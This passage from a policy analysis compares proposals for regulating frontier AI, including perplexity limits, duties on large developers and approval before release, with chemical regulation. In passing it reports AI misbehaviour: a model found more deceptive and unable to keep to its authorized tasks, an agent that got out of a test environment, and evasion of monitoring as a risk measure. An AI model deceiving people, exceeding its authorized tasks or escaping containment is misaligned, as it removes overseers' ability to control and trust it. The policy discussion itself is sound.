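Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on improving pretraining would shift developers' effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic says that it uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic is in a position to know this, and the evidence is relevant, but it doesn't show how much riskier reinforcement learning is than pretraining. Anthropic also competes with the company whose measure it is criticizing.

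Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress might continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Developers would also have more reason to work on reinforcement learning once a limit applied.

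Such a limit would backfire if *d* × *r* were greater than 1. Suppose developers shift their efforts and keep 70 percent of their earlier pace. If progress made this way carries 1.1 times as much risk as ordinary progress, the risk added each year falls to 0.7 × 1.1, or 77 percent of what it was. If it carries 1.5 times as much, the risk added each year rises to 105 percent, slightly worse than without the limit. Both risk figures are invented because nobody has measured the real one.

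Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, even in its simplest form. They think it would gain time and establish a standard that developers could improve. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If somebody stole those methods, or a company abandoned the limit, capabilities could jump, so they would also limit research into better pretraining methods.

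Kaplan would keep loss as one measure, alongside a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are close to named domains, since Anthropic's and Google's frameworks already have thresholds for loss of control and AI research.

A limit on perplexity resembles a restriction on a class of chemicals that share a measurable property, such as PFAS as Washington defines them. But a developer can deliberately change a model's perplexity, while renaming a chemical product doesn't remove the fluorinated carbon atom from its molecules.

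### Duties on the developer as a whole

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating AI companies instead of models. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. They think five to ten American firms are at the frontier. Banking law similarly sets different duties for institutions of different sizes.

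They leave open what the duties should be. A light version would require a company to regularly disclose any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training, storing or using. Stricter versions might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, outside auditors for risky decisions, or constant inspection like that of nuclear power plants. Because the duties cover everything the company does, no one has to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

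This would cover dangers that no list of model abilities can, because they do not come from a single model. A company might let a rival government steal a powerful training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with two models: a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own tests, but the two together could be dangerous. For eleven months, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on its contractor platforms, which was an organizational failure of this kind. Testing the model would not have revealed the problem, but an inspector who asked where each safeguard was running might have found it.

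American chemical safety law has a close equivalent. In 1990, Congress added a general duty to the Clean Air Act for companies that handle extremely hazardous substances, whether or not those substances are on the government's list. These companies must identify the hazards of an accidental release, run a safe facility and limit the damage if a release occurs.

A company could try to avoid the $1 billion trigger by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this kind of evasion, for instance by treating firms under common control as one, and that it would be obvious in such a small industry. Their trigger would go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, since the leading companies change less quickly than their models. It would still go out of date, because a billion dollars will buy more progress each year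 if AI does more of the research.

A harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well below the trigger. A user whom Claude refuses can already turn to an open-weight model, and duties on the largest companies would not apply to a smaller developer that released one. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They suggest making critical infrastructure more resistant to attack, and argue that the leading companies would need special rules in any case.

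### Approval before release

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test a product before taking the next step, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new drugs this way. Companies test more under this system because the regulator usually demands more evidence than they would on their own. They also have reason to behave well, since most of their future profits depend on drugs that still need approval.

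Requiring a regulator's approval before an AI model is released would answer the complaint that developers judge their own models. The regulator could also refuse a model over a danger that appears on no list. The closest chemical equivalent is the finding that EPA has had to make on each new substance since 2016. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of an advanced model and create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Congress has not passed it.

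Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for drug-style approval of AI models exist yet. A drug stays the same molecule after approval, but people can retrain an AI model, connect it to new tools or build it into another product, and each change may alter the risk. Requiring approval for every change would overwhelm the regulator, but requiring it only for the original model would let many dangerous versions escape review.

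Drug regulators also know what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have measured that risk for decades. With advanced AI, regulators often can't estimate how likely a harm is, and they may not know what the possible harms are. An AI approval office would probably ask first for existing tests, which mostly cover the domains developers have listed. The government would then keep the list instead of the company, but the list wouldn't be much longer.

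Timing is another difficulty. A drug that fails its trials can sit safely on a shelf, but an unreleased model can be stolen, or can do harm while its developer is testing it, as Anthropic's break-ins showed. Approval might therefore have to come before a large training run. To enforce this, the regulator would have to know about the run, which is easier while training requires huge data centers and harder if training becomes cheap or moves abroad.

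Even the FDA struggles to make companies complete tests after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the agency approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

Carpenter and Ezell still do not rule out approval. In 1906, the US government could only inspect and remove drugs already on sale. In the 1930s it began reviewing drugs before sale, and in 1962 it began requiring proof that they work. AI regulators could also learn gradually, though Carpenter and Ezell admit that this is dangerous if the worst harm comes early.

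OpenAI has already stopped a release on broader grounds than a domain threshold. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reports that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. Both problems can matter in any domain. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

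The case shows that general tests of a model's behavior can be definite enough to act on, which Carpenter and Ezell had reason to doubt in 2024. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and no law would have stopped it from releasing the model. Constantin reports that when an AI agent got out of a test environment in September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI uses this to argue that shared rules are needed to keep cautious companies from falling behind.

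### Where supporters disagree

| Option | Gap it closes | Main weakness | Closest chemical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for unlisted risks | Harms that nobody has named | Companies may not look hard | "Equivalent concern" under REACH |
| Compute trigger | Unnamed harms from very large models | Misses small but capable models | Duties that rise with tonnage |
| Perplexity limit | General ability gained in pretraining | May push developers towards riskier training | Class restriction based on a measurable property |
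| Duties on the developer | Failures of security and management | Leaves out smaller developers | General duty in the Clean Air Act |
| Approval before release | Developers judging their own models | Too late for harm during development | EPA review before production |

Supporters of these options disagree partly about what regulation is for. OpenAI, Kaplan, and Larsen and colleagues want a way to slow progress until safety methods catch up. Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly want governments and the public to learn what the risks are, so they would start with duties that produce information. They openly disagree with each other about how strict the rest of the regulation should be.

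Those who want to slow progress also disagree about how good a measure has to be. Larsen and colleagues would accept a flawed limit now because they expect the parties to improve it. Kaplan wants additional measures to make the limit harder to evade. The history of chemical regulation gives some support to both views. Firms easily got around restrictions on individual PFAS, but the EU's broader restriction still isn't law.

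Proposals for government approval differ in a similar way. Carpenter and Ezell want better tests and more regulatory experience before approval is required, whereas the MONITOR Act would give the government a veto without requiring either first.

Many of the options can work together. For instance, a law could require large developers to search for unlisted risks and let outside evaluators check the results. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid in which the law applies to a company once it has trained a single model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and the duties then cover everything the company does. They consider this a sensible intermediate step, although it would still exempt a company that built dangerous systems entirely from smaller models.
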